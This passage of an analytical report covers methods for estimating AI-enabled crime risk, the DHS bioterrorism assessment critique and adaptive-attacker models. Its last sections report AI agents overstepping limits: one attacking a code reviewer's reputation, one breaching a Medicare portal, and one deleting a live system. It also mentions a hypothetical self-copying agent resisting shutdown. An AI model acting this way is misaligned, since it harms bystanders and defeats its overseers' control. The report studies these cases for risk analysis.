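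The decomposed model gave a smaller figure, with the AI capability adding roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The figure is smaller partly because the model counts only the first major worm.

The two groups and the authors agreed fairly well on the size of the risk but not on its source. They disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are, and therefore about which attackers would cause most of the damage. This matters for policy because respondents thought that safeguards on AI models would mainly stop less skilled attackers. For the same total risk, strict safeguards could be justified if amateurs are the main threat but would do much less good if states are.

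The sample is the study's most obvious weakness. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The respondents also had no chance to discuss their answers and revise them, as they would have in a Delphi study.

The survey's timelines are also out of date. In the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (both dates are a year later in the main text). Halstead and Righetti wrote after the Mythos preview that both forecasts looked conservative, and that a model that capable, without safeguards, might already meet the test. The damage estimates are less affected because they are conditional on AI having the capability.

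### When multiplying goes wrong

If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, only if each 90% is conditional, meaning the chance of success for attackers who have already passed the earlier steps.

Suppose instead that each step has an overall success rate of 90%, but whether it works depends entirely on whether the firm looks after its computers. Every step works at the 90% of firms that don't and fails at the rest, so the whole attack also succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying the overall rates would understate the risk by more than half. Multiplying can also overstate the risk. If a noisy first step usually alerts the firm's security staff, later steps will succeed less often than they do overall.

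SaferAI handles the dependence between steps by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. This is enough in a simple chain, where an attacker who has passed the previous step must have passed all the earlier ones. At least some of the experts did consider what earlier success implied. With the strongest AI, they put the chance of completing the encryption step at nearly 100%, because attackers who got that far would already know the victim's systems well. The benchmarks account for another link between steps, which is that an AI model that helps with one will often help with others.

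Shared causes have the opposite effect when any one of several events is enough to do harm. If two kinds of attacker each have an independent 20% chance of releasing a worm, the chance of at least one worm is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. If both would instead release one if and only if the same tool leaked, the chance is 20%. GovAI's formula treats its five levels as independent, but a freely available AI model would give all five the same new capability at once. The formula may therefore overstate the chance of at least one attack, even if its estimate for each level is right, and obscure the chance of several attacks together.

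Leaving out alternative routes usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a fraud gang has a 30% chance of success through a supplier's hacked mailbox and a 20% chance through an imitation address. If it can try both independently, its chance is:

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 44%

If an attacker can try only one route, its chance of success is at most 30%. SaferAI's method distinguishes this case from one where the attacker can try more than one route, but its ransomware model allows only one way into the network.

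Leaving routes out of a model also makes safeguards look more effective than they are. If suppliers secure their mailboxes and the first route's chance of success falls from 30% to 5%, the estimated risk falls by five-sixths in a model with only that route. With both routes included, it falls from 44% to 24%, a reduction of less than half.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

People can make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance, but he won the nomination the following year. One result can't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, but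 a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even.

Reluctance to call any stage nearly certain makes the problem worse. Ten stages at 95% each give a 60% chance of overall success, compared with 11% if each is rated at 80%. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, multiplying each of the nine probabilities by 1.1 would raise the chance of success from 6.4% to 15%.

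Long chains can still be unlikely, and multiplying the conditional probabilities of their stages is not a mistake in itself. Someone who accuses a panel of the fallacy should be able to identify a stage whose conditional probability the panel set too low, or a route it missed.

Dividing an event into alternatives tends to raise estimates instead. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and a more detailed description usually makes the event seem more probable. For instance, people who estimate deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately tend to give a higher total than people who estimate deaths from natural causes as a whole. People showed the same tendency in the car-failure experiments.

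Analysts can influence an estimate without changing any evidence. A gang's success tends to look less likely when analysts list ten steps it must complete, and more likely when they list ten ways it could succeed. Detailed lists can correct for forgotten possibilities, but they can also lead people to overestimate minor ones.

The worm survey may contain an example. To estimate total damage, respondents gave probabilities for a series of ranges, including $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The median expert gave that range a 0.095% chance in the baseline. If such a disaster cost $3 trillion, that probability would add nearly $3 billion to the expected yearly damage, compared with a historical average of about $1 billion for major data-damaging worms. Halstead and Righetti considered the respondents' baseline totals implausibly high. Experts may have good reasons to fear an unprecedented disaster,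 but some might not have considered it if the form hadn't listed it.

### Asking for the final outcome instead

Given these problems, a panel could skip the stages and ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain capabilities.

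Organisers can recruit more people when they use direct questions, because each respondent has far fewer questions to answer. Experts also don't have to accept the structure of a model they think is wrong. Halstead and Righetti asked for direct estimates partly for this reason.

In reply, advocates of decomposition argue that a model helps people see why they disagree. If one expert puts the yearly harm from a crime at $2 million and another at $9 million, nobody can tell from the totals whether they disagree about how many gangs there are or how easily bookkeepers are fooled. With a separate estimate for each factor, a panel can see which disagreement matters most and look for evidence on it. The panel can also see which factors contribute most to the risk.

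Murray and colleagues add, in their paper on methods, that numbers make a model easier to correct. A claim that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly" is hard to disprove, but if a model predicts ten times the damage and losses stay flat, its authors know it needs fixing. This argument works less well for modest effects, because ransomware losses vary a great deal anyway. The average payment to criminals using one well-known ransomware service fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, and a change that large could easily hide a doubling due to AI.

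Direct answers can also be inconsistent with each other. The worm survey asked for the probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti used the answers to calculate a baseline expected loss of $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $990 million for the median superforecaster. When the same survey asked about total damage, the medians were $15 billion and $10 billion. The second question also covers smaller and repeated attacks, but a few huge attacks should account for most of the damage, so gaps of six and ten times are hard to explain. The inconsistency was noticeable only because the survey asked both questions.

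### Does decomposition improve accuracy?

Showing where experts disagree is useful even if the final estimate is no more accurate. Whether breaking a question into parts improves accuracy depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. Estimating the parts and multiplying them improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain number. For other questions, it often made the estimates worse.

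An example shows how both results are possible. Suppose a model has four factors and experts typically get each one wrong by a factor of two, in either direction. Some of the errors cancel, so the typical error in the product is about 2^√4, or a factor of four. That is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of three. If the experts underestimate all four factors because they underestimate AI, no errors cancel and the product is too low by a factor of 2⁴ = 16.

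Decomposition seems to suit questions about severe misuse of AI, since the numbers are extreme and very uncertain. But it helps most when people know more about the parts than the whole. An accountant may well know how often bookkeepers check new bank details, but nobody has much experience of how willing a hacker would be to release a worm built with AI.

The evidence also favours using only a few stages. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasting research in which simple models generally did as well as complex ones or better, especially when data were scarce. Extra factors create more chances for correlated errors and require more choices from analysts that outsiders will find hard to check. That is a good reason to prefer Halstead and Righetti's short model for worms, where there is very little data. SaferAI's longer model is easier to justify for ransomware, because police and security companies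 have published figures on several of its factors.

A panel can also use both methods with little extra work. The organisers could ask each expert to estimate the total yearly harm before showing them the model, then compare the answers with the product of the stages. Suppose the direct estimates for invoice fraud average $50 million and the model gives $9 million. The organisers should then ask the experts what is missing from the model. A detective might mention a route that isn't in it, or might admit to picturing one famous case that cost $40 million.

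## Allowing for attackers who adapt

The methods described so far give each of an attacker's choices a probability, as a forecaster does for a storm. But unlike a storm, a fraud gang that finds small firms phoning their suppliers can move on to other victims. Risk analysts argued about that difference at length after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. At DHS's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the method and published a severe critique, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (National Academies, 2008).

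### The 2006 assessment

A presidential directive had required DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on defence. DHS hired Battelle, a research contractor, which adapted event trees from nuclear safety to rank 28 biological agents by risk.

The tree has 17 stages. It starts with the kind of group that attacks (international, state-sponsored, domestic, or an individual or small group) and how often such groups begin an attack. The group then chooses one of eight types of target and one of the agents. Later stages cover acquiring, preparing and moving the material, and the authorities might stop the plot at several points along the way. The stages after that cover the attack and its detection. Separate models estimate the deaths at the end of each path. The National Academies committee counted about a billion possible paths in the full tree, or roughly 36 million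 per agent, though most end without an attack.

Experts supplied the probabilities. At first the organisers asked them a chain of yes-or-no questions: how likely is the group to choose option A, and if it doesn't, how likely is it to choose B? According to slides that DHS (2008) later released, the experts found this difficult, so they divided the probability among all the options at once and analysts converted the answers. For targets, they compared the options in pairs. For agents, intelligence specialists made a rough ranking, mainly by how familiar each agent was, and Battelle made its own assessment of how well each would suit an attacker. The two were combined like this:

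Selection probability = (specialists' rating)^0.6 × (Battelle's rating)^0.4

An agent that the specialists rated twice as likely as another therefore gained a factor of about 1.5.

For its 2008 assessment, DHS planned to let experts answer in relative terms. If an expert names the most likely of four options and rates the others 25%, 50% and 75% less likely, the relative weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These add up to 2.5, so the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Most people would find this easier than estimating four percentages directly. But it does not correct for a panel that is too narrow, and the committee found that most of the experts in 2006 worked for Battelle.

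### What the committee objected to

The committee's main complaint was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as fixed probabilities. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated deaths would change, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would not. That probability would also stay the same if the government stockpiled a vaccine. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probabilities of attackers' choices instead of taking them as inputs.

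*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five committee members, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. In its example, experts would have given al-Qaeda a small chance of choosing the World Trade Center and a small chance of choosing planes, and analysts would have multiplied these by the deaths and dismissed the risk. The example is less convincing than the objection behind it, because any specific attack has a low probability when many are possible, and these probabilities still add up to a substantial total if the model covers every attack. The more serious problem is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

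The committee also thought the model far too complicated. Experts gave a range for each probability, and the computer drew 500 samples from more than 3,000 such ranges. Yet for expected harm only the average matters. If half the samples put a stage at 10% and half at 30%, and H is the harm that follows, then:

0.5 × 0.1 × H + 0.5 × 0.3 × H = 0.2 × H

A single estimate of 20% would have given the same answer. DHS replied that the ranges showed how sure it could be that one agent was riskier than another, which officials needed to know. That seems right. The shortcut also fails when errors at different stages are correlated, as they would be if one expert overrated terrorists at every stage.

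A simpler problem was that DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total, with no absolute figures. The committee imagined a cheap alarm that cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, and pointed out that none of the published numbers would change. Relative figures can help officials decide which agent to study first, but not whether a defence is worth its price. DHS answered that White House officials had asked for relative rankings, and that its analysts could easily remove the scaling.

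The scaling also hid a mistake in DHS's formula for the expected number of attacks. If a group has succeeded once, and each further attack escapes the authorities with probability λ, the expected number is 1 ÷ (1 − λ). DHS had used 1 + λ ÷ (1 − λ)². With λ at 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but DHS's formula gives 91. DHS admitted the mistake and calculated that, at the model's average values, the error had roughly doubled the estimated risk. It didn't expect the ranking to change, because the error inflated every agent's risk in much the same way.

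The model took several days to run, according to a statistician on the committee (Banks, 2008), so officials could not easily use it to test new defences. The committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

### The defence of probabilities

In its technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) objected that the intelligence analysts had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide, so their estimates already accounted for an intelligent adversary. One committee member had accepted in a meeting that this was possible. The objection is fair for an estimate that assumes the defences in place at the time, but nobody can tell from that estimate what the same analysts would have answered if the defences had been different.

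DHS made a better point about the committee's alternative, which it called worst-case planning. In that model, terrorists always choose the most harmful option, which they could do only if they knew which one it was. Even the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and DHS had no data on those.

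DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run alongside the main one, confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. Since DHS was responsible for both analyses, their agreement is only modest support for the priorities. DHS did accept some of the advice, and planned to study decision models starting in 2009.

To answer the broader criticism, DHS commissioned Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst, to poll seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods alone and wanted to supplement them with others. The experts may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general method more than DHS's use of it.

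Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on what people know at the time. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack under current defences and revise it when the defences change. If airlines fitted their planes with protection against missiles, for example, terrorists would be less likely to try missiles, and experts could lower the probability of a missile attack. *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) made this case in a journal. Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment at DHS.

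Asking the panel again is practical when a government is considering one or two defences. If it could adopt or leave out each of ten defences separately, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and no panel will answer the questions that many times.

Attackers may also know more about some of their options than defenders do, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Suppose a fifth of small firms pay invoices without checking new bank details. A gang that sends 100 false invoices at random will reach about 20 of these firms. If it can first find out which firms don't check, it can send all 100 to them. An expert who relied on results from random attacks would then underestimate the gang's success by a factor of five.

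### Letting the attacker choose

The committee's alternative keeps probabilities for events the attacker doesn't control, such as a police raid. For each of the attacker's decisions, the model calculates what each option is worth to the attacker and assumes they choose the one worth the most.

One version, which the National Academies committee calls defender-attacker-defender, has three moves. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see. The attacker picks the most damaging option that remains. The defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The aim is to find the investment that makes the attacker's best option as harmless as possible:

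Minimise, over all defences, the maximum, over all attacks, of (damage − mitigation)

Invoice fraud shows why this can change a decision. Suppose a gang can spend the year sending false invoices to either small firms or charities, and would make €200,000 from a successful campaign. Its chance of success is 50% against firms and 40% against charities, so it can expect to make €100,000 from firms or €80,000 from charities. For the same money, the government can pay for either strong checks at firms, which cut the gang's chance there to 10%, or weaker checks at both, which cut its chances to 30% against firms and 25% against charities.

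The table gives the expected loss under three assumptions about the gang. In the first, a panel has fixed the odds at 70% for firms and 30% for charities. In the second, the gang sees the checks and takes the better option. In the third, its odds of picking each option are proportional to what that option is worth, so it favors the better one but doesn't always pick it.

| Defence | Loss if firms attacked | Loss if charities attacked | Fixed odds | Best option | Proportional odds |
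|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | €80,000 | €94,000 | €100,000 | €91,000 |
| Strong checks at firms | €20,000 | €80,000 | €38,000 | €80,000 | €68,000 |
| Weaker checks at both | €60,000 | €50,000 | €57,000 | €60,000 | €55,000 |

With fixed odds, strong checks at firms look by far the best, with an apparent saving of €56,000 a year. But a gang that chooses the better option will move to charities, which cuts the saving to €20,000. If the strong checks cost €30,000, they then cost more than they save, while the weaker checks at both firms and charities are still worth having. A developer that stops its own AI model from writing false invoices could likewise prevent less fraud than it expects if the gang switches to another company's model.

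The defender's last move can reverse the result. If the first plan also included a service that recovered half of whatever charities lose, the gang would still prefer charities, which would be worth €40,000 to it compared with €20,000 for firms. But the expected loss would be only €40,000, so strong checks at firms would again be the better plan.

Assuming that a gang always takes the best option is rather crude. With no checks in place, raising its chance of success against charities from 49% to 51% would shift every attack from firms to charities, so the third assumption is worth testing. *Defender-Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, a 2016 paper, also takes a middle course by assuming that defenders maximise their expected utility without requiring that attackers do the same.

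Another of the committee's techniques treats the payoffs as uncertain. The analyst draws them at random many times and counts how often each option comes out best. Suppose firms are worth €100,000 to the gang, but charities could be worth anything from €60,000 to €120,000, with every value equally likely. Charities are the better option in a third of the draws, so the gang's probability of choosing them is one in three. If strong checks reduce the value of firms to €20,000, the probability rises to 100%. The analyst can calculate both figures without asking experts to guess them.

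In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) compared a defender-attacker-defender model with standard probabilistic analysis. Parnell, who had chaired the committee, told Newswise (2009) that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate the risk. In the fraud example, once firms have strong checks, the fixed odds put the charities' expected loss at 0.3 × €80,000 = €24,000, but the expected loss is €80,000 if the gang moves to the charities.

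The comparison used an illustrative problem with invented data, so it shows that a ranking can change but not whether DHS had ranked its 28 agents wrongly. Parnell and his co-authors still used probabilistic analysis to estimate attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the harm that would follow.

### Finding out what the attacker wants

Someone still has to decide what each option is worth to the attacker. The committee's simplest assumption was that terrorists want to maximise whatever the government wants to minimise. The committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence, and argued that the assumption is cautious because terrorists with other aims would do less of the damage being counted. That is true of the total damage, but a defender who relies on the assumption might still protect the wrong place. One of the committee's appendices describes the assumption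 as an approximation at best.

In *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010) tried to work out al-Qaeda's objectives. Decision analysts normally interview the people making the decision, but this study used the writings and statements of al-Qaeda's members and spiritual leaders instead, mostly from 1998 to 2008. It sorted the objectives into types, including means objectives, which guide day-to-day actions, and fundamental objectives, which guide actions over a longer period. A later study, *Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies*, applied this approach to Islamic State and Hezbollah as well.

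Asking why an attacker wants something is a good way to tell means objectives from fundamental ones. A fraud gang wants bank accounts because it needs somewhere to receive money, so controlling accounts is a means objective. Getting money is closer to a fundamental objective. If banks close the accounts, the gang will probably still want money and look for another way to receive it.

Public statements are an imperfect guide to attackers' goals, because leaders write them to attract recruits and frighten enemies. The people who choose a target may have other priorities, such as outdoing a rival or holding their own group together, which they are unlikely to announce.

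Even a correct list of objectives doesn't show how an attacker trades one off against another. Suppose the gang wants money but also wants to avoid arrest. Attacking firms is worth €100,000 with a 20% risk of arrest, and attacking charities is worth €80,000 with a 5% risk. If the gang considers an arrest as bad as losing €100,000, it prefers firms:

Firms: €100,000 − 0.2 × €100,000 = €80,000

Charities: €80,000 − 0.05 × €100,000 = €75,000

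If the gang considers an arrest as bad as losing €150,000, firms are worth €70,000 to it and charities €72,500, so it prefers charities. An analyst could easily be wrong by that much, especially one who judges the gang's fear of prison by their own. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, experts predicted decisions in conflicts hardly better than chance, which is a reason not to trust such guesses much.

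The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Players may come up with aims or tactics that the analysts missed. But the committee warned that the exercise only reveals weaknesses and does not show which defence is the best investment.

### When a decision model is suitable

A decision model needs an attacker with fairly stable preferences. If a gang avoids risks in January and takes any risk in June because it owes money, values estimated in January will give the wrong answer. (Whether AI systems have preferences stable enough for this is a separate question.)

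To adapt, an attacker must also know which defences are in place. In the fraud example, the gang moves to charities only if it learns that firms have started checking. If the checks were secret, it would keep attacking firms and the expected loss would be €20,000, so strong checks at firms would be the best plan until the gang found out. The committee assumed that attackers can see large investments, which is reasonable for a national vaccine stockpile but much less so for a bank's fraud filter.

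Finally, the attacker's choice has to depend at least partly on what the options are worth. The attacker need not calculate perfectly, since weaker checks at both targets are still the better defence when the gang's odds of choosing a target are only proportional to what that target is worth. But fixed probabilities may better describe a group that sticks to the method it knows, whatever the defences.

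A panel that is unsure which kind of attacker it faces can compare the defences under each assumption. Brown and Cox recommend a similar method, robust decision analysis, when attackers may know more than defenders. In the fraud example, the expected loss with weaker checks at both targets is at most €60,000, while with strong checks at firms it could range from €38,000 to €80,000 if the gang can see them. A cautious government would choose the weaker checks, even though the strong ones do better under the panel's fixed odds.

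## Where the stages assume a human attacker

Panels mostly model attackers on people. RAND's capacity levels, for example, group ten experienced professionals with several months of work and a budget of up to $1 million, because skilled people are expensive and take years to train. These links between skill, time and money weaken when a criminal can get skilled work from an AI model, and some disappear when an AI system does harm that no person intended.

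### People who get their skills from AI

Money used to be a fair guide to skill because attackers had to hire it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They estimate that a very active AI agent produces about 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day, which cost about $75 at early-2026 prices. Ten agents working for 90 days would therefore cost:

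10 × 90 × $75 = $67,500

That is about 7% of the top budget for RAND's level of ten professionals. Ten agents can do a good deal of skilled work, though they are not equivalent to ten experienced criminals. In one test that Bollinger and colleagues describe, an agent built an app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with only one human intervention, which was unnecessary.

An attacker's knowledge also depends less on training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites a test of the practical biology knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. In August 2025, OpenAI found that a model it was about to release for anyone to download scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on it. The top models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. These models don't give an untrained person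 manual skill or a laboratory, but a panel can no longer assume that such a person has no access to expert advice.

Software skills have changed fastest. Bollinger and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2026, AI agents could complete well-defined programming tasks that take experts over four hours, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. Both figures are now out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task would take a skilled human if a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are a better guide to whether a gang could write a program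 than to whether it could open bank accounts in false names.

A gang of ten also needs ten people who trust each other, and any of them might demand a bigger share or talk to the police. AI removes that problem for the jobs it can do. It also raises the number of attacks a small gang can attempt. SaferAI's ransomware model estimated attempts per gang mainly from staff time. If AI does much of the work, a panel has to base its estimate on another limit, such as how many victims the gang can negotiate with or how much stolen money it can move.

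Relying on AI creates a new weakness for attackers. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues in an interview that models running on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". A gang that wants a more capable model must rent computing power or use a company's model, and either supplier can cut the gang off.

### Which targets repay the effort

An attack is worth attempting if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Let c be the cost of each attempt, p the chance of success, and m the cost of moving the money after a success. The gang breaks even when the victim's loss is:

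c ÷ p + m

Suppose each false invoice takes €200 of a fraudster's time and has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs €300 in payments to the people who move the money. To break even, the fraudster must take at least €200 ÷ 0.02 + €300 = €10,300 from the victim. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to €2, the minimum falls to €2 ÷ 0.02 + €300 = €400, and thousands of small firms become worth targeting. Moving the money accounts for €300 of that €400, and AI hasn't made that step cheaper in this example.

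Cheap labour may also change how scammers choose victims. Herley explained implausible scam emails as a way to put off everyone except the most trusting people. That makes sense when a person has to answer every reply. A gang that uses an AI model to answer them can handle sceptics' replies too, so it may write more convincing messages and reach people who used to be fairly safe.

### Whether attackers have adopted AI

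Criminals don't adopt every tool that would help them. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda proposed four factors that affect adoption, and different factors matter to different attackers. Lower costs attract people who want money, while the ability to reach many victims at once also attracts states and political groups. Tools that need little skill appeal to opportunists with no hacking experience. The fourth factor, getting past defences, can be a minimum requirement, because a cheaper tool is still an improvement even if it evades detection only as well as the old one.

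Lukošiūtė and Swanda then ask how much harm adoption would do, which depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack. AI-written phishing emails seemed to satisfy all four adoption factors, yet observed adoption was low in early 2025. Their potential impact was also low, because people could already write such emails and a beginner who had one still lacked the rest of the operation.

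Their most striking precedent comes from image recognition, where researchers have published thousands of papers since 2013 on tiny, calculated changes to a picture that make an AI model misread it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious actor using the technique to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

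Evidence on attackers' adoption of AI in 2026 is limited. A cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that AI models had achieved near-perfect scores on hacking tests, but that AI-driven attacks were not overwhelming the teams that monitor company networks. He said individual attacks involving AI did not look much different from other attacks. But he added that these teams don't record whether an attacker used AI, since their job is to stop the attack. His evidence makes a sudden surge in AI-driven attacks unlikely, but is compatible with many attackers using AI unnoticed for routine work. The FBI's figures for 2025 have a similar gap, because they depend on victims noticing that AI was used.

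The supply of models with weakened safety training is easier to measure. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 such models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals, and had 43.1 million recorded downloads. Researchers and hobbyists must have made many of those downloads, so the figure shows that refusals are easy to avoid but is much weaker evidence of how many criminals have avoided them.

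A panel should estimate adoption separately from capability and put a date on its estimate. The question of adoption changes when the AI system is itself the actor, because its adopters are then ordinary businesses that don't want to attack anyone.

### Three incidents

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews contributions, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new code and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his reputation. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the code was clearly AI-generated and that the agent was autonomous enough to reply to the rejection with a link to its post.

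The best source is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, in which Shambaugh, the reviewer, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The operator, who came forward anonymously, said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also reported sending it messages of five to ten words, often telling it to reply to people without asking, and not seeing the post before publication. Nobody has verified that account. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

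The second incident began in June 2026, when OpenAI asked an agent to find information on public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, a statistics portal run by Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, initially denied the agent some of the information. The agent got around the restrictions on 18 June and wrote files to an internal server. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it also read public and non-public files. The portal held no individual medical records.

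ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. The company found the breach on 11 August during a search for misbehaving models. It emailed the Australian government at a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra too.

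The third case involved no break-in. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, that had a routine repair to make in December 2025. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

These incidents conflict with several assumptions that panels make about attackers:

| Assumption | Why it usually holds for people | What may hold for an AI system | Evidence |
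|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker has a reason to do harm or accept it | Crime carries risks | It has only a task, or a goal that nobody can read | Medicare breach, on OpenAI's account in ITPro |
| The objective is itself harmful | The attacker gains from the victim's loss | A harmless objective leads to harmful steps | Cloud outage, in Bollinger and colleagues |
| The target is worth attacking | Attacks take time and effort | The target is in the way of a task | Reviewer and Medicare incidents |
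| The means reflect money, training and team size | People must learn skills or hire them | An employer or operator supplies skills, tools and access | All three incidents |
| Tiredness limits the attack | People sleep | It continues day and night | 59 hours of activity, in Shambaugh |
| Punishment deters | People fear prison and disgrace | Only the people responsible for it can be punished | Mostly argument; no good test |
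| A complex attack needs accomplices | Few people have every skill | One system, or several copies, can do it all | Mostly expert opinion |
| The attacker stays the same | A person has one body and one past | Its model, instructions and accounts can change | Operator's unverified statement to Shambaugh |

### Motivation and objective

The agent breached the Medicare portal because it had a question to answer. Criminals would have had little reason to break in, because the portal had no personal records to sell, and a foreign government would hardly have taken the risk for health statistics. Australia's deputy prime minister said the data was not especially sensitive and had since become public, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*. If a panel had used Whitney and Thompson's method to assess threats to the portal in May 2026, every attack by criminals or foreign governments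 would have scored poorly for motivation, and a consistency check might have removed them all.

The usual question, "Why would anyone want to do this?", wrongly rules out pathways where the attacker is an AI agent, because an agent can do damage without gaining anything. The question works for human attackers because people seldom commit crimes they have nothing to gain from.

An AI system might also have a goal that people cannot read. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that collects computing power and copies itself because it can't finish its task if someone shuts it down. The harm would be a side effect. Analysts studying a new criminal group can learn from its statements, friends and past crimes, but for such an agent they would have only its developer, its training and where it was working. A threat modelling researcher they interviewed said that nobody can detect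 goals, only behaviour. Another interviewee, who works on AI safety, doubted that science had established whether current systems have goals in the human sense.

Objectives are easier to identify, but they look harmless when the AI is the actor. A panel on invoice fraud might list six objectives, all of them ways to take money. The list for an AI actor includes finding a statistic, repairing a program and collecting an overdue bill, and businesses give agents thousands of similar jobs. The danger is in what the agent might do when a job turns out to be difficult.

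In the reviewer's case, the agent's instructions also contributed. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and had instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. The file also had instructions to be decent to people and not leak private information. Shambaugh notes that the file was quite tame and contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. An expert who read the file in advance might have predicted that the agent would argue with reviewers, but probably not that it would research a reviewer's life.

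### Target and means

Experts normally rank targets by what an attacker could gain from them, which would put an unpaid reviewer of charting software near the bottom. He became a target because he refused an agent's request. Other people who can refuse an agent something, such as a bookkeeper who won't approve a payment or a moderator who deletes its posts, could become targets for the same reason.

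Human contributors to free software have also long written angry posts about reviewers who rejected their work, so a panel that knew the field could have listed this pathway for a human. But an attack like this takes less effort with an agent. A person has to be angry enough to spend an evening on such a post, whereas this agent produced one in the course of its work. The post was also effective, as about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side.

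An AI model can even attack a target by accident. NDTV Profit reports that one of Meta's models hacked into another company's systems during a security test in 2026, after a setup error had given it access to the internet. The model was meant to hack, but not into that company's systems, so ranking targets by value would not have helped predict this attack.

The means of attack change most when the attacker is an AI system that already has access. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, begins with gathering information, acquiring resources and getting in. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent working inside an organisation can skip all three. The coding agent at Amazon already had permission to change the live system, so there was no intruder to detect.

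The same problem would defeat the best safeguard against invoice fraud, which is for the bookkeeper to phone the supplier on the number on file. That call will expose a criminal's false invoice. But if the supplier's own AI accounts agent is billing customers for fees they don't owe, the supplier's staff will find the invoice in their system and confirm it.

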